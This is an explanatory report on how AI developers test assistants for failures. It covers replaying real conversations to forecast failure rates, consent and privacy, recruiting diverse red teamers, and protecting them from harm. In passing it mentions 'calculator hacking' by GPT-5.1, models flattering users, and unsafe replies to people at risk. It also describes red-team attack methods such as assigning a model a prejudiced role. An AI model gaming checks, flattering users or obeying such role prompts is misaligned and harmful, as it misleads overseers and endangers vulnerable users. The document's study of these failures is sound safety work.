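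To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's real conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. The failure rates differed from those in real use because the testing software didn't exactly match ChatGPT. This mismatch explains most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With perfectly matched software, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. For this series of models, then, using the previous model's conversations caused less error than the differences between the testing software and ChatGPT.

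Web searches and files are especially hard to copy because they change after the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. The researchers took about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees and had another model imitate the tools' responses. They showed a third model pairs of conversations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original conversation, the code as it then stood, records of other tool responses and read-only versions of online services, that figure rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the same as guessing.

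There is less evidence that the method finds new kinds of failure. The researchers know of only one that appeared in ChatGPT during the period, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. Their audit would have found it before release, but they ran it afterwards. After the release of GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. They take this as evidence against any new kind of misaligned behaviour occurring in more than about one reply in 35,000. But the calculation assumes the audit detects any kind of failure that appears at least ten times in the sample.

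### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024 in return for letting the collectors publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would fail more often in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

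For two more models, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that 95 per cent of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to tell whether a failure will affect one reply in 1,000 or one in 5,000. The forecasts were much worse for failures linked to tools and longer tasks, which are largely absent from WildChat. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent were just a single greeting.

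Outsiders can also give the same real messages to models from several companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 WildChat conversations and 15 models from four companies, using an OpenAI model as the judge. Anthropic researchers had earlier compared eleven of these models using invented conversations, and the two rankings of those eleven were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that their judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also from OpenAI.

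The rankings do not show how often each model fails in conversations with its own users. An outsider would need the company's private conversations to check that. WildChat is also not a good source of conversations from people in crisis, because people who agree to publish their chats may keep the most sensitive ones to themselves.

### Whose conversations a developer replays

The forecasts for ChatGPT also left out many users. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, which do not appear in a user's history, and traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex and software from other companies that runs on OpenAI's models. For technical reasons, they also excluded conversations with attached files. They studied only the Thinking versions of the models, which reason before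 replying, so they left out people who used only other versions.

These exclusions could remove some of the situations that testers find hardest to imagine. A woman whose husband reads her chat history has a good reason to use a temporary chat. A tenant facing eviction may upload the landlord's letter. A nurse may use an account from her hospital, and by default OpenAI does not use content from its business, education and healthcare products to improve its models. Williams and colleagues therefore say their rates best represent the conversations left after filtering, not all use of ChatGPT.

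Heavy users also count for more, because the software picks messages rather than people. That is appropriate for estimating the share of replies that will be bad, but not the number of people who will receive one.

People who gave up on the product hardly appear in old conversations. A Yoruba speaker who got three useless replies and left contributed only three messages. If a better model brings her back, she may ask for things that no earlier conversation contains. Old conversations probably predict next month's messages from existing users better than they predict messages from a new country, since Seegmiller and Preum found much larger differences between places than between time periods.

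Even among existing users, the mix of requests may affect failure rates as much as the model does. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical failure varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next. OpenAI also adjusted its instructions and safeguards during those periods, so users may not have caused all the variation. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available, and warn that their results are not evidence that the method would work after a major change in what a model can do.

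The method also tests only one new reply. It can start from the fortieth message of a long conversation, the kind of situation Microsoft's testers missed with Bing, but the old model wrote all the earlier replies. If a new model flatters users more, and someone gradually stops seeing her friends because of it, a single reply will not reveal this. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. A longer replay would also need a simulated user to write the human side, which would bring back the faults of stand-ins.

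### Teenagers' conversations

Williams and colleagues do not report users' ages or say whether they removed conversations with minors. OpenAI's settings do allow it to use some teenagers' conversations. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can choose whether OpenAI may use the teenager's conversations to improve its models. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists this setting as on by default, as OpenAI also did in June 2026. But *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a version of the same help page from August, listed it as off by default. OpenAI may have changed the default twice, or one version may be wrong. Either way, the setting shows only whether OpenAI may use a conversation, not whether the researchers replayed it.

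OpenAI tests its models separately for users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better on these tests than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in six categories, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. The tests use some of the hardest examples derived from real use, and the company warns readers not to treat the results as estimates of how often teenagers encounter failures in these categories. The system card also describes a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is evidence about how the model works for OpenAI's staff, who have little in common with teenagers using ChatGPT.

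### How an overall rate hides a small group

Even if a developer replays conversations from every kind of user, an overall failure rate can conceal a serious change for a few of them. Suppose a group makes up 0.1 per cent of users and sends the same share of messages. With the old model, 1 per cent of replies to everyone are failures. With the new one, the rate for the group rises to 10 per cent and stays the same for everyone else. The change in the overall rate is

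0.001 × (10% − 1%) = 0.009 percentage points

The overall rate therefore rises from 1 per cent to 1.009 per cent. In a sample of 100,000 replies, the developer would expect 1,009 failures instead of 1,000, but chance alone commonly moves such a count by 30 or more in either direction. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the developer would need about 19 million replies from each model. If the developer could identify the group and measure it separately, about 100 replies from each model would be enough.

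According to OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies, or about one in 27,000, and 0.15 per cent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If those users sent 0.15 per cent of messages and received all of the unsafe replies, about one in 40 of the replies they got would be unsafe. The true rate for this group is probably lower, because some of the unsafe replies surely went to other people. But the published average is compatible with either a small problem or a grave one for the people most at risk.

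Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample riskier conversations more heavily and then reweight the results. The developer would still have to publish each group's rate separately.

### Consent and the cost to privacy

To report results for teenagers or people in distress, the developer must know which conversations are theirs. After removing identifying details, it would have to add an estimated age or a judgement about the person's state of mind. A collection of conversations labelled "suicidal" could do great harm if it leaked. People in small groups are also easier to identify. In a sample of 1.3 million conversations, a group that makes up 0.1 per cent has 1,300. Split across 20 languages and five age bands, that is an average of 13 per combination, and a few details about a school or an illness might be enough for someone to recognise the writer.

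OpenAI already estimates users' ages for the teen version of ChatGPT and looks for signs of crisis in conversations. It could count failures by group within those systems and give its researchers only the totals. That would be less intrusive than creating a new set of labelled conversations, but it would still use sensitive guesses about people in a way they may not expect.

Consent is a problem even without such labels. Paid testers know they are taking part in a test and can stop. A user who writes to ChatGPT in distress is looking for help, but her messages become available for testing unless she has changed a setting that many people probably never look at. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company trains ChatGPT on users' conversations unless they opt out.

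There is also a moral objection to relying on people the company has already exposed to its product. The old model may have answered them badly, and OpenAI chose many of its challenging prompts for that reason. The replay doesn't expose them again, since they never see the new reply, but the last step, checking the forecasts, has to wait until the new model is replying to real people.

Refusing to use the old conversations would not undo any harm, and it could leave the next user in the same situation less protected. The objection is much stronger against a company that launches a product for a new group without testing it and expects the first users to supply the evidence. Speakers of a language that an assistant has never supported, for example, have left few conversations to replay, so they bear the risk unless someone tests the assistant on their behalf before release.

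### What stress tests are still for

OpenAI thinks deployment simulation is better at showing the range of failures that users are likely to meet, while traditional tests are better for rare but severe ones. It does not propose to replace red teaming with simulation. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure failures that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10 per cent chance of including it, but if each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had one conversation a week, it would happen about 90 times a week.

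A set of hard prompts can also show quickly whether a fix has worked. OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* compares the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 on such prompts. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27 to 93 per cent on mental health and from 51 to 98 per cent on emotional reliance. These increases probably overstate the improvement in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. But a random sample would have been a slow way to check the fix, because at GPT-5.4's rate only about five in 100,000 replies reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs.

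Hard prompts can also cover situations that rarely appear in a random sample. For Astra, OpenAI used conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent, so the model has to connect hints from several. Someone had to choose to include such conversations in the test and decide what a safe reply would look like.

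## How recruitment could change and what it would cost

A developer that wants different people to write its tests and judge the replies has to find them, pay them and sometimes protect them from being harmed by the work.

### Quotas and assigned topics

The simplest change is a quota. The developer decides how many testers it wants from each age band, country or language, and keeps recruiting until it has them. Quotas keep the people who sign up fastest from dominating the pool, but they only balance the characteristics the developer lists. Google DeepMind recruited testers by gender and ethnicity in its STAR project, and still only 1 per cent of them were 65 or older.

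Most of the cost comes from screening people the developer doesn't use. Suppose 2 per cent of the workers on a platform are 65 or older, and half of those accept an invitation. To fill 30 places, the developer has to screen 3,000 workers. At 50 cents per questionnaire, screening costs $1,500, or $50 for each older tester, before any testing starts. If the developer also wants them to speak a language that one worker in ten speaks, it has to screen 30,000 workers, and the platform may not have that many.

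A developer can also assign each tester a topic and a group to ask about, as STAR did. This covers subjects that testers would neglect if they chose their own, but it can turn testing into a checklist. Ren and colleagues interviewed a red teamer at a social media company whose four team members each monitored a different set of keywords and discussed nothing beyond them. Another interviewee tested a government chatbot in China using a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. Thirty older testers working through such a list would probably find much the same failures as thirty younger ones.

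None of the six early exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined gave a large crowd of testers both open-ended instructions and plenty of time. Crowdworkers usually had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to stay with subjects that easily produced harmful replies. A developer could assign the topic for the first hour of a session and let testers use the second hour as they liked. The second hour would add to wages but not to recruitment costs, which may be the larger expense for hard-to-find testers. Specialists would still have to assess some of what the testers found.

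### Clinicians and youth workers

Recruiting practitioners mainly improves how well replies are judged, and a small panel is cheap. Cha and colleagues gave 19 practitioners a $75 gift card each for 50 to 60 minutes of their time, or $1,425 in total. The team recruited them through emails to groups of social workers, social media posts and personal contacts.

Practitioners cannot reliably predict how users will react to an AI system. An engineer who worked on a psychological therapy product told Ren and colleagues that psychologists had helped guide its training. He said its questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them. The company shortened the questionnaires because users with possible psychological problems grew impatient with long ones.

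The company learned this from users. Under its plan for those who became distressed, staff offered to talk in person, and a counsellor from a partner institution followed up. The engineer considered this support a duty because the users were helping to test the system. A developer that wants to do the same has to pay for counsellors as well as testers.

Practitioners may also advise a company without testing its models. OpenAI asked its network of physicians to advise and to test. An adviser who comments on a draft policy can improve the rules for replying to a suicidal user, but has to use the model to find out whether it breaks those rules.

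### Teenagers as testers

Teenagers can test AI systems themselves, within limits. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran two-hour workshops with 17 people aged 13 to 17 in a city on the US East Coast. They asked the teenagers to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and the suggestions in Google's search bar. An output counted as broken if the teenager disagreed with it or thought it was wrong or could hurt people.

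After the first round, the teenagers had a 15-minute lesson on bias in AI, then a second round about half as long as the first. Next, they used a prototype tool to compare the images that two similar prompts produced, such as "boy with a bow" and "girl with a bow". The tool included questions about how harmful any bias was, whom it could harm and how to reduce it.

The teenagers drew on their hobbies, their social identities and their knowledge of fast-moving trends. After the lesson they had better-developed ideas about what to test, though some of the improvement may have come from practice. No adults did the same exercise, so the results don't show which problems adults would have missed.

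Paying the testers $10 an hour cost $340 in total, excluding the researchers' time, recruitment and the ethical review. The sample was also unusual, because the researchers recruited partly through after-school science and technology programmes. Fifteen of the 17 testers were girls, and all but two or three had some experience of computing.

Solyst and colleagues told the teenagers not to enter personal information or anything inappropriate for school. The rule protects them, but in a chatbot test it would exclude a question about self-harm or an adult boyfriend. Teenagers could still check whether an assistant understands their slang, explains homework clearly or gives sensible advice about a quarrel with a friend, but a developer would need other sources for the most dangerous conversations.

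Research with minors often requires a parent's permission, and Cha and colleagues cite evidence that this requirement leaves the young people at highest risk least represented. A boy who asks a chatbot about his father's drinking is unlikely to ask his father to sign a consent form. Young people who do take part may hide sensitive facts if the researchers cannot promise confidentiality.

### Public events

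A public event can test more topics without bringing in more kinds of people. *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025) describes an event at a 2025 conference for people who work on online safety, where participants role-played conversations with a "virtual therapist" and a history tutor. One participant, playing someone with depression, asked for the tallest buildings in New York City, and the chatbot listed them. When participants switched from English to Spanish, models that had kept to appropriate limits began giving explicit, unrequested advice on infidelity.

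These findings are useful, but safety professionals, campaigners, academics and regulators played the students and therapy clients. An organiser who wants testers more like the users could hold the event at a library or a community college.

Red-teaming events that rely on volunteers take a lot of work to organise and have no obvious way to grow, as Gillespie and colleagues point out. The organisers have to negotiate access to the models, and they depend on the companies' goodwill for anything to change afterwards. Volunteers also need support, and Gillespie and colleagues argue that people may need help without asking for it. They were replying to organisers who saw an event as safe because nobody used the therapists on call.

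### Testers who have lived with the harm

The most detailed evidence on how testing harms members of the targeted group comes from South Korea. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* is about people who studied at universities outside the Seoul area. Koreans call these universities by the derogatory word *jibangdae*, and the stereotype that their graduates are less capable affects hiring, friendships and marriage.

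The researchers advertised on two Korean online communities and received 117 applications. They chose 20 students and graduates aged 19 to 38, who had described earlier experiences of the stereotype. Each received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, which included 20 minutes of training, 45 minutes attacking a chatbot of their choice, a break with a breathing exercise, and an interview.

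Participants could use templates for common methods of attack, and most adapted them to things they had seen or feared. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in some districts wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. He asked ChatGPT to play a parent who interviews a *jibangdae* graduate and then criticises him to a friend. In ChatGPT's response, the parent called the tutor shabby and unsure of himself, though the prompt had not included those insults. Another participant asked whether to go on a blind date with a *jibangdae* graduate, then reused the approach with the model playing an employer and the organiser of a student programme.

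Participants also asked more about a subject when a reply gave them the same uneasy feeling as an encounter they remembered. One said that someone without the experience "can't ask deeper questions". This may be true, but no one without the experience took part, so there was no comparison to test it.

The success rates for different strategies are weak evidence about the value of experience. Assigning the model a prejudiced role worked in 26 of 37 attempts. Pushing it to be more aggressive worked in all nine attempts, but participants probably tried this mostly when the model had already begun to cooperate. They also judged for themselves whether an attack had succeeded.

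Questionnaires before and after the attacks showed that participants' distress rose by slightly more than one standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, about 17 of the 20 participants felt more distressed afterwards. Negative feelings rose by almost as much, and participants became more conscious of the stigma against their group.

Participants' collective self-esteem also fell: they felt less worthy as members of their group and thought that others valued the group less. The evidence for this drop is weaker, because its p-value was 0.049 and a strict correction for testing six main measures would require a value below about 0.008. The increases in distress, negative feelings and awareness of stigma all meet that threshold. Participants' self-esteem as individuals did not change significantly.

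Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One of the five described a pounding heart and began to accept the model's statements about people like her. Another participant took the replies as public opinion, saying "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me." One man felt ashamed because he had to present himself as inferior in his attacks.

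But 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short, and most were willing to do it again. Many were proud of their successful attacks and felt they were protecting others from the same treatment. Several became more sceptical of chatbots they had trusted. These reports may be somewhat too positive, since participants had volunteered for an unpleasant task and were speaking to the people who designed it.

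The study had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of insults to one's own group from the effect of 45 minutes of offensive text in general. Researchers could separate the two by randomly assigning people to try to get a model to produce offensive text about either their own group or another one. The study also did not check how participants felt weeks later.

### Protecting testers

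The Korean participants did this work once, but professional testers may do it every day. Gillespie and colleagues compare these testers with social media moderators, some of whom have developed post-traumatic stress disorder from the material they review. Testers also have to invent abusive material themselves, and may suffer "moral injury", distress at having acted against their own values, even when they know the purpose is good.

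In the Korean sessions, researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress, and participants received full pay if they stopped early. The researchers also suggest giving testers credit for finding good replies, because some participants were comforted when the model defended their group. They did not compare these safeguards, so it is unclear which are worth paying for. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, by Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, proposes adapting methods that actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators use to protect themselves. It treats testers' mental health as a matter of workplace safety, which would make protecting it part of the employer's normal costs.

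A tester told Ren and colleagues that his company gave some guidance in meetings but expected staff to look after their own mental health. At another company, managers gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography from men to women, because men had complained or left and the managers thought women were less likely to quit. This made the team more female, but it also gave an unpleasant job to people with less power to refuse it.

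A developer that recruits from mistreated groups risks asking people to relive discrimination for $38 while keeping most of the benefit for itself. Higher pay would help, and so would letting testers choose the subject, stop at any time and see what the company changed.

### The people whom screening keeps out

The Korean researchers excluded seven applicants whose answers suggested symptoms of trauma, such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness, and gave them information about counselling. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the researchers could not learn how a contemptuous reply affects these applicants, who may be among the people it would hurt most.

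Researchers also cannot ethically expose suicidal users, people with psychosis or children whose parents abuse them to an untested model, so the test leaves out the people a failure could harm most. Drug regulators faced a similar conflict when they kept women out of early trials. The Korean results also suggest that screening for resilience may change what testers report. Participants who were happier with their university became less distressed, although a correlation among 20 people is weak evidence.

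One option is to interview people after they have recovered. A woman who asked a chatbot about suicide two years ago may remember which reply made her close the app and which made her phone her sister, while a tester could only guess. But memories change, the company has probably replaced the model, and the interviews would leave out people who died or are still too ill to take part.

Donated conversations avoid some of these problems. A former user could give researchers the messages she sent during a crisis, remove what she wants to keep private and explain what happened next. The developer could then replay her messages to a new model, and clinicians could judge the replies without her having to read them. Unlike a user who never changed a data setting, she deliberately chooses to share a particular conversation, at a time when she is well. People may still withhold the conversations that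 embarrass them most, and chats often contain details about relatives who have not agreed to share them. Parents might also offer the conversations of a child who has died and cannot consent.

Public records can include cases that no recruiter could reach. Cha and colleagues prepared their scenarios using two sources that a social worker had recommended: a collection of child abuse and neglect cases in the United States, and a memorial to children who died because of harms linked to social media. Such collections, however, contain mostly the worst outcomes, and they rarely include what a child typed or might have typed to a chatbot.

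People who are screened out of attacks could also still help in other ways. One of the seven Korean applicants might have been able to review the list of harms or describe a situation for someone else to test. An adult could reasonably object if a researcher decided that even this was too dangerous for her. The researcher has a strong case for overruling her when the task is to provoke 45 minutes of insults, but a much weaker one when it is to read a page of questions with a counsellor available.

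For people in crisis, donated conversations combined with an interview seem the best of these methods, because the conversations preserve the exact messages and the interview covers what the user did afterwards. The developer would still have to find people willing to donate, and it would learn about past crises rather than new kinds of crisis.

### What stands in the way inside companies

Recruiting different testers achieves little if the company ignores their findings. Red teamers in China told Ren and colleagues how this happens. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced a "blue team" of 17 senior engineers defending the system. In another case, the whole red team was four part-time interns. If a developer hired people who had lived with controlling partners, their reports might go to staff with equally little authority.

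Managers also have reasons to hope that testing finds nothing. Eleven interviewees said that red teaming began after the software was built, and four said it sometimes took place just before release. At that stage, a serious finding requires expensive changes and delays the launch. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the defenders should win, because this would avoid trouble later.

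Another interviewee had tested weather prediction software. His managers enjoyed the false disaster reports his team produced and considered using them for publicity. But when the testers got into the underlying system and paused its sensors, the managers were furious and told them to stop. The developer of an AI assistant might react the same way if testers showed that the assistant had to be retrained a week before launch.

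Regulation can encourage a company to do only the minimum. A red teamer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, since regulators were unlikely to single it out. A company with that aim has little reason to pay for testers whose findings no regulator has asked about.

Confidentiality makes it harder to recruit outside testers and to learn from employees. Gillespie and colleagues note that employees may be unable to raise concerns publicly without breaking a non-disclosure agreement. Outside testers of an unreleased model usually have to keep it secret too. A contractor may accept this as part of the job, but someone who took part to protect her community may want to warn its members about what she found.

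As a result, subtle risks to vulnerable users often become visible only after release. One interviewee's company surveyed its users and found that an elderly person who had received false information from its AI system was unlikely to trust the technology again. Testers could use such a survey to decide what to look for, but only if someone runs it before they start. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend that companies begin red teaming early and combine it with research on users. Starting early would mean repeating some tests as the model changed, but companies could fix problems before they became expensive.

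### Publishing who the testers were

A developer can publish a description of its testers cheaply, since it has to collect most of the information to recruit them. A 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues found no standard for what companies should disclose about red teaming. Companies usually published pay rates for crowdworkers but not for experts, and none of the six exercises in the review came with a full account of its cost.

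Feffer and colleagues drew up a list of questions for anyone who organises such an exercise. The questions cover why the organisers included or excluded people, how varied the team was, how many members came from outside the company, what expertise and incentives they had, and what the team might overlook. With those answers, a reader could see, for example, that a team that found no problems with how an assistant handled eating disorders included nobody who had ever had one.

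A disclosure rule can leave open who does the testing, as the rescinded American executive order of 2023 did. According to Gillespie and colleagues, the order required developers of models that posed serious national risks to share the results of all red-team safety tests, but its definition of red teaming did not specify who should take part. If testers report no failures of a certain kind, a regulator who receives only the results cannot tell whether the model has none or the testers lacked the experience to recognize them.

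The number of testers in each group doesn't show how much testing each group did. A small minority of Anthropic's crowdworkers made most of the attacks, so a table of the whole pool could mostly describe people who contributed very little. A developer should also report the number of sessions from each group, the languages they used and the tasks they received. To protect testers' privacy, it can combine small groups and leave out sensitive traits that might identify someone. Having to publish what people tested would also make it harder for a company to recruit a few of them just to make its table look good.

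### A plan for $100,000

Suppose a developer has $100,000 for one round of human testing before it releases a new assistant. It sets aside $20,000 to represent people who should not be asked to attack the model and to care for those who do attack it. This pays for 100 hours of work by clinicians and youth workers at $75 an hour ($7,500), 30 interviews at $150 each with people who donate past conversations ($4,500), and counselling and follow-up ($8,000).

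The other $80,000 pays for testers. A general sample of adults matches the users as closely as possible by age, country, language and purpose. The developer also oversamples some small groups, with 30 testers in each. A two-hour session costs $100 for a general tester and $200 for someone from an oversampled group, including recruitment and supervision. These prices are assumptions, set well above the pay in the Korean and teenage studies to allow for costs those figures leave out. If *n* is the number of general testers and *g* the number of oversampled groups, the budget is

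100*n* + 6,000*g* = 80,000

The next table compares four ways to spend it. It assumes that the assistant fails in 5 per cent of the general sample's sessions, and that there are 12 small groups, each with 0.1 per cent of users. In each group, one member in ten would meet a failure that affects nobody outside the group. The last column shows how many of those 12 failures the testers would find on average.

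| Groups oversampled | General testers | Margin of error on the 5% rate | Group failures found, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | ±1.5 points | 0.9 |
| 4 | 560 | ±1.8 points | 4.3 |
| 8 | 320 | ±2.4 points | 7.8 |
| 12 | 80 | ±4.8 points | 11.5 |

A developer that spends its whole budget on the general sample gets the most precise overall rate but misses almost all the failures that affect small groups. Oversampling eight groups finds about seven more of these failures and increases the margin of error by less than one percentage point.

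Oversampling all 12 groups looks better still, but only because the table assumes that the developer has already identified every group that matters. The general sample can also reveal failures among groups the developer has missed. If a failure affects one session in 100 among people outside the listed groups, 320 general testers have a 96 per cent chance of encountering it, and 80 have a 55 per cent chance. Eight groups is therefore a sensible compromise at these prices. A developer that mainly wants to compare its overall failure rate with the previous model's should choose fewer.

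The developer can save money on somewhat larger groups by counting the general testers who already belong to them. If speakers of a language make up 5 per cent of users, the 320 general testers should already include about 16 of them, so 14 more would be enough. The developer then has to reweight the results when it calculates the overall rate.

Before release, the developer might recruit testers from six groups: teenagers, people over 70, speakers of each of two languages it has barely tested, people who have left a controlling partner, and people who have recovered from an eating disorder. The teenagers would need a guardian's consent and would test only everyday subjects. Every tester would spend one hour on an assigned topic and one hour on a problem they chose, and could ask to avoid particular subjects.

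The $12,000 for the last two groups should stay unspent until the assistant has been in use for a few weeks. By then, complaints and conversations may have revealed groups that nobody thought to list.
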